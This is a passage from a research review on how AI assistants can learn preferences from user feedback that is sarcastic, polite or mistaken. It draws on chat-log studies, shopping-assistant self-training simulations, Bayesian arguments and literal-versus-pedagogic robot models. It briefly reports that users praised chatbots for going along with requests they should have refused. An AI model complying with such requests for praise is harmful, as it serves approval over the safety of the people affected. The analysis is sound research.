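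In a separate test of how well the method adapts to one person, a model's answers beat the untrained version's more than 85% of the time after only 50 exchanges. A model that adapts this quickly could also learn quickly from remarks it misreads. The experiment could not show this, because the user was played by a language model told to use "straightforward language".

### What real conversations contain

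In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied how people respond to chatbots, using two public collections of conversations. WildChat comes from people who got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their chats, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes largely from people trying out and comparing chatbots. The researchers read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback, counting those that rephrased a request or asked for something the answer left out. Most of the feedback was negative, and praise was rare.

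Sarcasm is more of a problem because praise is rare. Suppose that out of 1,000 replies, 30 sincerely praise the answer and 500 respond to an unsatisfactory one. If 2% of those 500 are sarcastic praise, those 10 replies are only 1% of the total but a quarter of all apparent praise.

The share of sarcastic remarks is unknown, and it can't be calculated from Liu and colleagues' figures because they had no label for sarcasm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) shows that sarcasm occurs in these conversations. It describes a pattern of activity inside a language model that, in ordinary text, is strongest when a fictional character makes a sarcastic comment. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same pattern was strongest on sarcastic messages from users and on answers in which the chatbot was playing a sarcastic character. The strongest examples don't show how common sarcasm is, but researchers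 could use such a pattern to find possible cases and then count them by hand.

GPT-4o-mini had difficulty recognising feedback in general, and sarcasm would probably make the task harder. When it labelled whole conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Even sincere praise can be a bad training signal. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average in both collections. Liu and colleagues read some of them and found users praising chatbots for going along with requests they should have refused. This praise accurately reflects what the users wanted, but a developer would not want to train on it.

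The researchers then tried several ways of training on the feedback. These are the results for the small model Vicuna-7B with LMSYS conversations. MT-Bench contains short questions that researchers wrote, and WildBench contains longer, harder requests from real users.

| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage answers that drew praise, discourage those that drew complaints | 6.09 | 21.3 |
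| Imitate a stronger model's answers to random requests | 6.37 | 28.9 |
| Imitate its answers to requests where the original answer drew complaints | 6.53 | 28.7 |
| The same, but the stronger model also sees the complaint | 6.68 | 24.5 |

Sorting answers by whether users praised them or complained about them did not help on the short questions and made the model worse on the hard ones. This method worked better with another small model, Mistral-7B, though imitating a stronger model's answers still helped much more. Using the content of the complaints gave the best result on MT-Bench but a poor one on WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely.

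These results are much less encouraging than those of Chen and colleagues, probably because their game is much simpler than ordinary conversation. Every reply in the game concerns the same task, and "good" nearly always means that the model chose the right shape, whereas in a chat log it could be praise for an essay, encouragement to break a rule, or sarcasm.

### Learning from reactions every night

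The effect of misread remarks can also build up if a system keeps training on its own conversations. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) reports 127 simulations of this, some lasting a simulated year. In most of them, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters acted as a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It attempted 30 purchases a day, and a simulated shopper reacted to each one. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from, and the model trained on those overnight. Each morning it took a test of 50 purchases it never trained on, scored from 0 to 100.

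Kongsilp mainly varied the judge of the model's attempts. When the judge knew the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, it improved for about a week and then got worse, even when it also saw what the shopper had said. In five runs of that kind, each lasting a year, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

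The alternative was a separate small model that rated attempts from the shopper's reaction and did not change during a run. It received the request, the shopper's words and what the shopper did next, such as leaving or repeating the request, but not what the assistant had bought. It classified each reaction as approval, disapproval or unclear, and the assistant learned nothing from the unclear ones.

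To train this judge, Kongsilp used a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, to label over 100,000 reactions. Because difficult cases are rare in real data, Qwen3-32B also wrote several thousand of the reactions, some of them sarcastic or politely unhappy. When it later labelled its own sarcastic reactions, it read about half of them as approval, although it had been told that sarcasm was not a clear verdict. It also read about half of the politely unhappy ones as approval. It had also done poorly on the sitcom dialogue in PILAPS. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but someone building a cheap judge might well use a model of this size for the labels.

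Kongsilp first tried a judge that only scored each reaction, with a simulated shopper who behaved somewhat like a real customer. After the first night, scores in three of the five runs fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered, because the assistant had almost stopped buying anything. That night, each of these runs had trained on one to three failed attempts that the judge had mistaken for successes. In one of these attempts, the assistant bought nothing for a shopper who wanted loafers. The shopper said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left, and the judge gave the attempt the top score.

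Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and only then whether the verdict is good or bad. Sarcasm, hedging and thanks for the effort are all supposed to fail the first check. On 2,622 reactions from the earlier runs, the new judge classified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as approval, compared with 15.8% for the old one. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances as approval, 59% compared with 70%.

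| Judge | Scores after 14 days | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true outcome | About 62 | About 62 on day 60 |
| Scores every reaction | 55 and 57; three runs at 0–3 | Not tested |
| First asks for a clear verdict | Four runs at 53–60; one at 0 | Four runs at 9–22 and one at 0 on day 60 |

The new judge worked well for two weeks in four of the five runs. The fifth run collapsed after training on a single attempt, on the first night, in which the model politely gave up. The other four then declined slowly, although failed attempts made up no more than 10% of their training data. By day 60 they performed no better than runs in which the model judged itself.

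One possible reason is that the judge rejected so many attempts that the assistant learned from only about 2 a day, compared with 20 or 21 when the judge knew the true outcome. Kongsilp doesn't think this fully explains the result, because models in an earlier experiment learned from even fewer attempts and kept their gains for two weeks. A run in which the judge knows the true outcome but accepts only two attempts a day would help settle the question.

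### How much damage a few misreadings do

Across 97 of the 14-day runs, models that learned from a larger share of failed attempts tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation exaggerates the effect of learning from failures, because a model that has already collapsed has almost nothing else to learn from. The runs in which the judge knew the true outcome also strengthen the correlation, since their models learned from no failed attempts and scored high. Without those runs, the correlation was −0.61.

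The first night gives better evidence because all the models started at about the same level. In 20 runs, a separate judge read the shopper's reactions. Seven of the 20 models learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended with scores between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, only one ended below 28, and it had never learned from anything. Early mistakes matter so much because these models learned from at most six attempts on the first night, so one failure could make up much of the training.

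Kongsilp's figures allow a rough estimate of how often this should happen. The untrained assistant bought something in about a fifth of its tasks, so about 24 of its first 30 attempts would end with no purchase. The simulated shopper politely gave up after about half of those, or 12. A judge that misreads 15.8% of these 12 would approve about two failures on the first day, close to what happened in the runs that collapsed. With an error rate of 1.0%, about one run in eight would include such a mistake.

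The simulated shopper responded with polite thanks to every failure that caused these collapses. It was never sarcastic, so the experiments don't measure the harm that sarcasm does. If it had responded sarcastically to 8% of the 24 failures, matching the rate of irony that Gibbs recorded among friends, and the judge had read half of those remarks as approval, as Qwen3-32B did, there would have been about one false approval on the first day. The small judge might do better, since it ignores any reaction that it isn't confident about.

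Sarcasm can be harder to filter out than politeness. A judge can learn to tell a polite "Thank you for trying" from praise for a good purchase because the wording differs. But someone who receives the wrong shoes can say "Perfect, exactly what I needed," just as a satisfied customer would, and a judge that doesn't know which shoes arrived has only those words to go on. *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* gives a similar example, a sarcastic review that reads "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." The detector called it sincere because nothing in the text conflicted with the praise.

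There are other reasons not to generalise too far from Kongsilp's results. The models were tiny by current standards, most conditions had only three to five runs, and the shopping assistant learned little beyond completing a purchase. A larger model with a harder task might not lose its abilities after one bad night. Kongsilp also designed the two-question judge after seeing the polite give-ups, and its labelling instructions included an example almost identical to the one about the loafers. Its low error rate on such remarks is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of misleading reply.

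### When the user doesn't know

Kongsilp also tried the two-question judge in a customer service test called τ²-bench, where a language model plays a customer who wants to change a booking or an order. Here the judge read the customers correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed. The customers could not see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the assistant for changes it had not made. In one case, a customer thanked the assistant for cancelling all their flights when it had not finished cancelling them.

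Over 30 days, the completion rate of the larger assistant, with 1.7 billion parameters, fell from 23% to 4% on test tasks. Learning from customers explained only part of the drop, because the rate also fell to 13% when the judge knew the true outcome. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% was not statistically significant. But on airline bookings, the assistant did clearly worse with the customers' reactions than with the true outcomes. Its completion rate fell from 25% to 2% with the reactions and rose from 28% to 35% with the true outcomes.

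Praise is therefore trustworthy only if the speaker knows what happened, as well as being self-aware, sincere and literal. The airline customers meant exactly what they said but were wrong about the result, so their praise would have misled even a perfect interpreter of sarcasm.

Kongsilp suggests learning from what people do, such as returning an item or repeating a request, as well as from what they say. People may politely thank an assistant for the wrong shoes, but they are unlikely to keep them out of politeness. Some actions also reveal problems that the user discovers only later.

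Actions are ambiguous in their own way. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer. They point out that a missing action is not a complaint, because someone can read a useful answer without copying it. People also copy some kinds of answer much more often than others. Facts may go straight into a document, while a friendly chat rarely does, however much the user enjoyed it. Their method therefore estimates two things for each answer, the chance that the user liked it and the chance that this user would act on liking it. It assumes that

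$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user copies the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if they like it, and $T$ is 1 if they are inclined to act. Under this assumption, nobody ever copies an answer they dislike. That is reasonable for someone writing a report, but people also copy terrible answers to show their friends how bad they are, and the method would count each of those copies as approval.

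## Can a learner detect sarcasm before it knows what the speaker wants?

A judge that knew which shoes had arrived could detect the sarcasm in "Perfect, exactly what I needed," because the shopper's order states what they wanted. An owner who says "Lovely, nice and black" about their toast usually hasn't said how they like it. The remark is sincere if they like charred toast and sarcastic if they don't, and the assistant is trying to learn that preference from the remark.

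The weather experiment avoided this problem because the speaker and a friend looked out of the same window, and nearly everyone prefers sunshine to sleet. Kao and Goodman accounted for 91% of the variation in people's irony ratings using whether the word was positive, whether the weather was good, and how the two combined. An assistant that doesn't know how its owner likes toast can't tell whether the owner will think a slice is good, so it can't compare the owner's words with the situation.

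### Why the words alone cannot decide

Let $w$ be the weight that an owner gives to charred toast. A wholly ironic owner always talks as a sincere person with the opposite preference would, so for any remark $u$

$$P(u \mid -w, \text{ironic}) = P(u \mid w, \text{sincere})$$

After $n$ remarks, Bayes' rule gives the relative probability of the two explanations as

$$\frac{P(w, \text{sincere} \mid u_1, \dots, u_n)}{P(-w, \text{ironic} \mid u_1, \dots, u_n)} = \frac{P(w, \text{sincere})}{P(-w, \text{ironic})}$$

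A sincere lover of charred toast and an ironic hater of it are equally likely to make these remarks, so the remarks can't help the learner tell them apart. If the learner initially assigns the sincere lover twice the probability of the ironic hater, that ratio will be the same after a thousand remarks. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about behaviour has the same form, with the planner in place of irony.

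Real people are ironic only some of the time, but a learner still can't tell what they want from their remarks alone. Suppose an owner praises dishes they want 98% of the time and dishes they don't want 30% of the time. With enough remarks about each dish, a learner could separate the often-praised dishes from the rest. But it would hear the same remarks from an owner who disliked the often-praised dishes and was nearly always sarcastic about them. To choose between these owners, the learner has to assume that people praise what they want more often than what they don't, which is true of almost everyone but can't be learned from the remarks.

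### What one remark is worth

To interpret a single remark, the learner needs those percentages in advance. The 98% and 30% are only illustrative, as are the results that follow from them. If the learner starts with a 10% chance that the owner wants charred toast, then praise raises it to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.98}{0.10 \times 0.98 + 0.90 \times 0.30} \approx 0.27$$

A literal learner that allows for a 1% error rate would use 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.98 and 0.30.

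| Chance that the owner wants it, before the remark | After praise, allowing for sarcasm | After praise, literal learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 92% |
| 50% | 77% | 99% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.9% |

The literal learner ends up nearly certain whatever its initial beliefs. The learner that allows for sarcasm still treats praise as evidence that the speaker likes the thing praised, but its conclusion depends heavily on what it believed at first.

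Criticism from this owner is much stronger evidence than praise, because the owner criticises only 2% of the outcomes they want and 70% of those they don't. Praise multiplies the odds that the owner wants something by about 3.3, while criticism divides them by 35, so it takes three remarks of praise to cancel one criticism.

### Starting from what most people like

The best reply to the symmetry argument is that the learner can start with information about what people usually want. Most people dislike burnt food and interrupted sleep, and a language model can already predict such preferences fairly well. If only one owner in ten likes charred toast, the learner can sensibly start with a 10% probability that its owner does, and it should suspect sarcasm when the owner praises charred toast.

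Allowing for sarcasm works well on average. Out of 100 owners, about 10 toast lovers and 27 others would praise a charred slice. The literal learner takes all 37 to be sincere and is wrong about 27. The learner that allows for sarcasm treats each of the 37 as probably sarcastic and is wrong about only 10.

However, those 10 are the people who like charred toast and said so. The learner makes fewer mistakes overall, but its mistakes are about people with unusual tastes, whom it most needs to hear from because it could not have guessed what they want. The problem is worse for rarer tastes. If one person in a hundred likes charred toast, sincere praise raises the learner's estimate that the speaker likes it from 1% to only about 3%.

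Repeated praise helps the learner if the owner decides separately each time whether to be sarcastic. The learner that started at 10% would reach 54% after a second remark and 79% after a third, and the one that started at 1% would need four remarks to pass 50%. But if people who hate charred toast tend to make the same joke about it every morning, the remarks after the first add little evidence.

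In *You Really Didn't Get That?*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar error in how language models interpret Chinese online comments. One commenter mocked the news that a person with Down syndrome had become a lawyer, and DeepSeek V4 Pro interpreted the comment as a tribute to the lawyer's achievement. Hong and colleagues say that models commonly make this error, replacing an unpleasant opinion with a more acceptable one. A preference learner that did the same would miss what the speaker really thinks.

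Better detectors may rely even more on such expectations. Nimase and Hong (2024), in *When Do “More Contexts” Help with Sarcasm Recognition?*, combined several ways of representing a text and correctly classified between 72% and 84% of the texts in three standard collections. After reading some of the errors, they concluded that a model might need to learn social biases to avoid them. For example, it might need a bias against conspiracy theorists to recognise one sarcastic comment in an argument about gun control. They examined only a few cases, so they could not show how much accuracy depends on bias. But a model biased against conspiracy theorists would also be more likely to mistake their sincere comments for sarcasm.

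Common opinion is also a weaker guide than the toast example suggests. The detector in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* compares a remark's tone with how "an average member of society" would judge the situation. The two clashed in 24.5% of the texts that the detector classified correctly and in 28.6% of those it got wrong. Removing its separate estimate of the speaker's intention reduced its accuracy more than removing the size of the clash. One reason may be that the detector has to infer the situation from the text alone, so if the text is praise, it may infer a situation that deserves praise.

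### Tone and punctuation

To tell sincere speakers from ironic ones, a learner needs a cue that one group produces more often than the other. An ironic tone of voice is an obvious candidate, because someone who sincerely loves charred toast has no reason to use it.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025) compared combinations of transcript, sound and video on an English and a Chinese dataset. These are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed sarcasm and false alarms:

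| What the detector received | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript and video | 64.6 | 67.4 |
| Transcript and sound | 70.3 | 73.5 |
| Sound and video | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| All three | 73.3 | 74.7 |

Adding sound to a transcript helped the detector more than adding video. On the English recordings, the detector did slightly better with sound and video than with a transcript and sound, although a sound recording also contains the words. It still made many mistakes with all three, and tone doesn't help when a speaker delivers sarcasm deadpan.

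Writers sometimes mark sarcasm explicitly, as when Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Kolchinski and Potts (2018), in *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection*, worked with 533 million Reddit comments and estimated that these tags mark only about 11% of the sarcasm. A missing tag is therefore weak evidence that a comment is sincere.

Punctuation can mislead a sarcasm detector. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A GAN and LLM-Driven Data Augmentation Framework for Dynamic Linguistic Pattern Modeling*, describe a comment that affectionately called internet users "harsh", in quotation marks, for worrying that rescue workers were not getting enough rest. Their detector labelled the comment sarcastic, partly because of the quotation marks.

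### What the speaker has said before

Some people are sarcastic much more often than others, and a learner that knows its owner can take this into account when interpreting praise. If an owner praised 80% of unwanted outcomes rather than 30%, praise would raise the chance that the owner wanted the outcome from 10% to only 12%. If the owner praised only 1% of unwanted outcomes, praise would raise that chance to 92%, about the same as for the literal learner.

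Several studies have found that knowing the author helps. The survey *Was that Sarcasm?* (2024) reports how accurately a detector built by Bamman and Smith in 2015 classified tweets with different kinds of information:

| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The tweet alone | 75.4% |
| Tweet and the message it answers | 77.3% |
| Tweet and its audience | 79.0% |
| Tweet and its author | 84.9% |
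| Everything | 85.1% |

Almost all the improvement came from the author's profile and earlier tweets.

Oprea and Magdy (2019), in *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm*, tested detectors that never saw the tweet they were classifying. On tweets labelled by whether their authors had tagged them as sarcastic, a detector that used only the author's earlier tweets scored 0.922 out of 1, against 0.863 for one that used only the tweet itself. Using both raised the score to 0.934. On a smaller set labelled by outside readers, the best detector that used only the author's history scored 0.546. When Oprea and Magdy relabelled the same set by the authors' own tags, it scored 0.827. An author's history therefore seems to predict what the author means better than it predicts what strangers think the author means, which is encouraging for preference learning because a learner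 needs the intended meaning.

However, a detector that ignores the remark can only recognise sarcastic people. It would treat a sarcastic owner's "Lovely" about charred toast much like their "Lovely" about a perfect omelette. A learner that knows an owner is often sarcastic can give their praise less weight, but it can't tell which praise to reverse.

The learner also has to find out how sarcastic its owner is. Kolchinski and Potts gave a detector the number of sarcastic and non-sarcastic comments each commenter had previously made. In Reddit's politics forum, where 3% of comments carried the sarcasm tag, this raised the detector's score from 58.7 to 64.7 out of 100. In a general question forum, where only 0.5% did, the score rose from 56.9 to 57.7. On a balanced sample of the whole collection, the counts did not help. The counts came from "/s" tags that commenters added themselves. Few owners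 will label their sarcasm for an assistant, and without labels the assistant would have to recognise past sarcasm before it could count it.

Wang and colleagues found that the most useful part of an author's history was how often they had been sarcastic. This rate let the detector recognise "This is truly genius" as sarcastic when the author was often sarcastic. But a generative model had produced many of the comments and user histories, so this is weak evidence about real people. Calculating the rate also required somebody to have judged whether the earlier comments were sarcastic.

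### What has happened in the conversation

Earlier messages can supply what a sarcastic remark leaves out, such as what went wrong or what the speaker had asked for. Kolchinski and Potts cite a study of Reddit comments in which human readers needed more context, such as a forum's norms or the author's history, about 30% of the time. *Context vs. Human Disagreement in Sarcasm Detection* (Jang, Jakob and Frassinelli, 2024) also found that context generally matters for both people and language models.

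Hong and colleagues tested eight language models on 4,735 multiple-choice questions about indirect and playful comments. The models averaged 68.7% when given the preceding conversation and 29.6% when given only the comment. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. People scored 90.8% on a sample of the questions with the conversation included.

This drop of 39 points overstates how much context matters in general, because annotators had removed questions they judged answerable without it. In Bamman and Smith's test, which had no such filter, adding the message a tweet replied to improved accuracy by only about two points. The benefit for a household assistant probably lies between these two figures and depends on how often the owner's remarks refer to earlier events.

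The useful context was also spread across the conversation. Hong and colleagues tested three of the models with one part of the conversation removed at a time. Accuracy fell by 6–7 percentage points without the original post, 4–5 points without the surrounding replies, and only about 1 point without the message directly above the comment. An assistant that kept only that message would therefore lose most of the benefit of context.

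Conversation does not remove the symmetry entirely. If the owner said last week that they hate charred toast, the assistant can use this to interpret today's "Lovely", but only if last week's remark was sincere.

### Criticism and later choices

People rarely criticise what they like, so last week's criticism was probably sincere. If the owner liked charred toast and was always being ironic, they would have to complain about it regularly, which would be strange. The learner can therefore give more weight to criticism and use it to interpret praise. This helps less with owners who seldom criticise anything openly, some of whom may complain through sarcastic praise.

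The owner's next action can be better evidence. Suppose the assistant offers a charred slice and a golden one, and owners take the kind they prefer 90% of the time. After one remark of praise, the learner gives a 27% chance that the owner likes charred toast. This rises to 77% if the owner takes the charred slice and falls to 4% if they take the golden one. The choice helps the learner tell sincere praise from sarcasm because sarcastic owners still usually take the toast they like.

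The assistant can also use an owner's choices to measure their sarcasm. Once it has seen which foods the owner picks, it can check how often they praised dishes they later avoided. From this it can estimate how often they praise outcomes they don't want, and replace the made-up 30% with a figure for this person. The estimate would apply best to similar situations, since someone who is sarcastic about food may be serious about the heating.

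Even so, the learner has to assume that the owner's choices reflect what they want, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish this. The owner might take the charred slice to spare someone else from eating it. The other clues need assumptions too, such as that this owner uses a particular tone for irony or rarely criticises what they like. A literal learner also makes one when it treats 99% of praise as sincere. Deciding which statements are sincere therefore always depends partly on an assumption about the speaker, and a designer can only choose one that is more realistic and easier to check.

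## When a learner is unsure, should it believe the words, reinterpret them or ask?

Given the figures in the toast example, an assistant that hears "Lovely" about a charred slice should put the chance that its owner likes charred toast at 27%. It still has to decide what to serve tomorrow, and it could believe the praise, treat it as a complaint, or ask. The best-known argument about this kind of choice is that taking people literally is safer when nobody knows how a particular person behaves.

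### The argument for a literal robot

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two kinds of humans and two kinds of robots. A literal human does what is best for them, while a pedagogic human chooses actions that will teach a literal robot what they want. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot assumes that the human is teaching.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and needs to learn whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes either route equally often, but a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees someone take the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal lowers the chance that grass is allowed to one third. A robot that assumes the human is pedagogic lowers it to zero, because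 a teacher would have used the grass. The pedagogic robot is now certain on little evidence if the person was only walking home, while the literal robot is merely less sure than it could be if the person was teaching.

Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. Let $H_L$ and $H_P$ be the literal and pedagogic humans, $R_L$ and $R_P$ the two robots, and $U(H,R)$ a payoff that human and robot share, such as how accurately the robot infers the goal. Then

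$$U(H_P,R_P)\ \ge\ U(H_P,R_L)\ \ge\ U(H_L,R_L)\ \ge\ U(H_L,R_P)$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_P$ is the best possible response to $H_P$, so $R_L$ cannot do better with that human.
2. $H_P$ adapts to $R_L$, and this adaptation does not lower the payoff.
3. $R_L$ is the best possible response to $H_L$, so $R_P$ cannot do better with that human.

A literal robot with a pedagogic human therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal human. So the literal robot seems safer for a designer who might mistake literal people for pedagogic ones, or the reverse.

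### Sixty people on coloured tiles

Milli and Dragan tested this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people steered through small grids. Reaching the goal earned 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or took away 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others were teachers. They knew that another person would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that they would also earn that person's points. The teachers visited several safe colours, or looped over the same safe tiles, more often than the other participants did.

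The robots had to infer which of the eight reward functions each participant had. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one with people who were teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, but the pedagogic robot's more elaborate assumption clearly didn't help it, even with the people it was meant for.

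One reason is that not everybody in the teaching group taught. The pedagogic model described only 70% of the group better than the literal model did. When the researchers simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways the researchers did not identify.

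Assuming that people are trying to be informative sometimes makes a learner more accurate. In the flight-booking game of Lin and colleagues, the model that reasoned about why travellers chose their words was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the words only as descriptions of a flight. However, the researchers tested it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best, and a model built on the assumption that people communicate well should do well on those.

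### Why the proof does not cover sarcasm

The proof requires that a literal robot does no worse when the human changes their behaviour. Teaching meets this condition because the teacher adapts to a literal robot. Sarcasm can break it, because a literal robot does much worse when its owner starts saying "Great job" about burnt dinners. If the condition fails, the proof can't rank the two mismatched pairs, and either could do worse.

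The order reverses in one case based on the toast figures. Suppose 1,000 owners each comment on a charred slice, and 100 of them like charred toast. Plain-spoken owners praise 99% of what they like and 1% of what they don't. Sarcastic owners praise 98% of what they like and 30% of what they don't. The table shows how many owners the learner gets wrong when it has to say whether each one likes charred toast.

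| | Plain-spoken owners | Sarcastic owners |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 10 | 272 |
| Learner that expects sarcasm | 100 | 100 |

Whether it is safer to take people literally or to expect sarcasm depends on how common sarcasm is. When each learner is wrong about people, the literal learner makes 272 errors and the learner that expects sarcasm makes 100. The lower count is weak evidence of skill, because the learner that expects sarcasm simply concludes that nobody likes charred toast. If the sarcastic owners praised fewer than about 11% of the slices they disliked, the literal learner would make fewer errors than the other learner with both groups.

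Exaggeration fits the theorem better. An owner who says "I'd kill for a coffee" to make sure the assistant notices the request may well help a literal learner, though the exaggeration may stop helping when the assistant has to choose between the coffee and the stew.

### How wrong can a model of the speaker be?

The ranking does not carry over, but the experiment still gives a reason for caution, because an elaborate model of people can do more harm than a simple one if it is wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports a related result for simulated people with various biases. Assuming that they were all roughly rational did far more damage than their biases did when the robot knew about them. Irony, similarly, causes trouble when the learner doesn't know about it, since an owner known to be ironic all the time is as easy to learn from as a sincere one.

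Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of people will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. They work out which errors the standard models can tolerate, but those models describe how people act, not how they speak.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found both good and bad news. When people can choose from a continuous range of actions, some tiny error in the model can always produce a huge error in the reward. To construct such a case, though, they had to place the error exactly on the actions that the learner happened to observe. Under a further assumption, they proved that

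$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameters, $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred ones, $D$ measures how far the model's predictions are from people's actual behaviour, and $c$ is a positive constant. Improving the model of people steadily lowers the upper limit on the error. The researchers saw this pattern with a policy trained to imitate ten people playing a lunar landing game, who tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As the learner's model changed from assuming a near-perfect pilot to behaving more like these players, the error in its inferred reward shrank.

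The further assumption, called strong log-concavity, roughly means that if an action becomes less likely as the reward changes, it can't become more likely again as the reward keeps changing in the same direction. Sarcastic praise can violate this. An owner says "Great job" often about an excellent dinner and seldom about a mediocre one, but may say it more often again about a disaster. The guarantee therefore does not cover an owner who saves sarcasm for the worst failures.

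Language models may also be slow to change their view of a speaker. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested three models on instructions that left out details, and all three filled the gaps sensibly from context. With a speaker called Literal Lisa, feedback showed that this was often wrong, but Claude still chose the contextual reading in 92.4% of such cases, GPT in 79% and Gemini in 70%. An assistant built on such a model might keep reading hidden meanings into the words of an owner who never intends any.

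### Better predictions, worse inferences

An obvious remedy is to improve the model until it predicts people's behaviour more accurately. Milli and Dragan show that this can backfire. Their counterexample is abstract, but it translates easily into remarks about nine dinners, three of which the owner liked:

| | "Delicious" | "Great job" | "Yuck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks about the 3 liked dinners | 2 | 1 | 0 |
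| Remarks about the 6 disliked dinners | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models both predict that the owner responds to two thirds of liked dinners with "Delicious" and to the rest with "Great job". For disliked dinners, model A predicts "Great job" one third of the time and "Yuck" two thirds, exactly as observed. Model B reverses these proportions, so it predicts twice as much sarcasm as there is. Model A predicts the nine remarks better, giving them four times the probability that model B does.

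Each model can also be used to infer from the remarks which dinners the owner liked, starting from even odds. "Delicious" and "Yuck" are unambiguous. When the owner says "Great job", model A gives a 50% chance that they liked the dinner, and model B gives 33%. The owner actually liked one of the three dinners that got this remark, so the probability of being right about all nine dinners is $(1/2)^3$, or 12.5%, for model A and $(1/3)(2/3)^2$, about 14.8%, for model B. Model B therefore makes better inferences, even though it is the worse predictor.

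This happens because both models wrongly start from even odds, when the owner disliked two thirds of the dinners, and model B's exaggerated view of sarcasm happens to offset that error. If both started from the correct odds, model A would score 14.8% and model B 12.8%. So a designer can't judge a model of sarcasm only by how well it predicts remarks. The designer also needs to test the whole learner, including its prior, on people whose preferences are known.

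### Two ways to get praise wrong

A learner that believes sarcastic praise does more of what the person hates. If a robot burns dinner because it believed sarcastic praise for the last burnt one, its owner will at least notice and can complain more plainly.

A learner that detects too much sarcasm fails less visibly, because it can dismiss any sincere statement that conflicts with what it already believes. (RSA)² gave sincere remarks only a 0.77 probability of being meant literally, which shows how easily this happens. The error can also reinforce itself if the learner treats its guess as a fact. Suppose the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the owner likes charred toast. It hears a sincere "Lovely", decides that this is probably sarcasm, and records a complaint. With the rates for sarcastic owners, the complaint lowers the chance to 0.3%. When the owner says "Lovely" again, the learner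 is 99% sure that this is sarcasm too. A learner that kept both readings open would by then have put the chance that the owner likes charred toast at 54%.

Dismissing criticism would be more dangerous than dismissing praise, because criticism is how people stop a machine from doing something. Ironic criticism is fairly rare, so a designer would lose little by letting the learner doubt praise but forbidding it to treat a complaint as approval. If an owner shouts "Stop, that's horrible!", the machine should stop, even though the owner may be teasing.

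### Acting on both readings, or on neither

A learner that can't tell which reading is right can work out how good each action would be under each reading, weight the results by the readings' probabilities, and choose the action with the highest average. That action need not be a compromise between the readings, such as serving lightly burnt toast.

A learner that minimises expected loss may act on the less likely reading. Suppose a guest says "Never put peanuts in my food", and the learner is 95% sure that the guest is exaggerating a dislike and 5% sure that the guest has an allergy. If leaving out the peanuts loses 1 point for flavour and an allergic reaction loses 1,000, then including them has an expected loss of 50 points. The learner should leave them out, even though it thinks the literal reading is unlikely.

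The learner can also abstain and learn nothing from an ambiguous remark. This prevents the self-confirming error, but it discards the evidence that even a sarcastic owner's praise provides. In Kongsilp's simulations, ignoring unclear reactions prevented most of the early collapses but left the assistant little to learn from. Abstaining whenever a remark seems implausible also introduces a bias, because the learner then ignores people with unusual tastes when they say what they like.

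### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the likelier reading is wrong 27% of the time, and acting on it when it is wrong causes a loss of $L$. Acting immediately then loses $0.27L$ on average, so a question that settles the matter is worth asking if it burdens the owner by less than that. If a disappointing breakfast is as bad for the owner as losing ten minutes, a question that bothers them as much as losing 2.7 minutes breaks even. $L$ should also include any future breakfasts the same mistake would spoil, which makes questions about lasting preferences more valuable than questions about a single meal.

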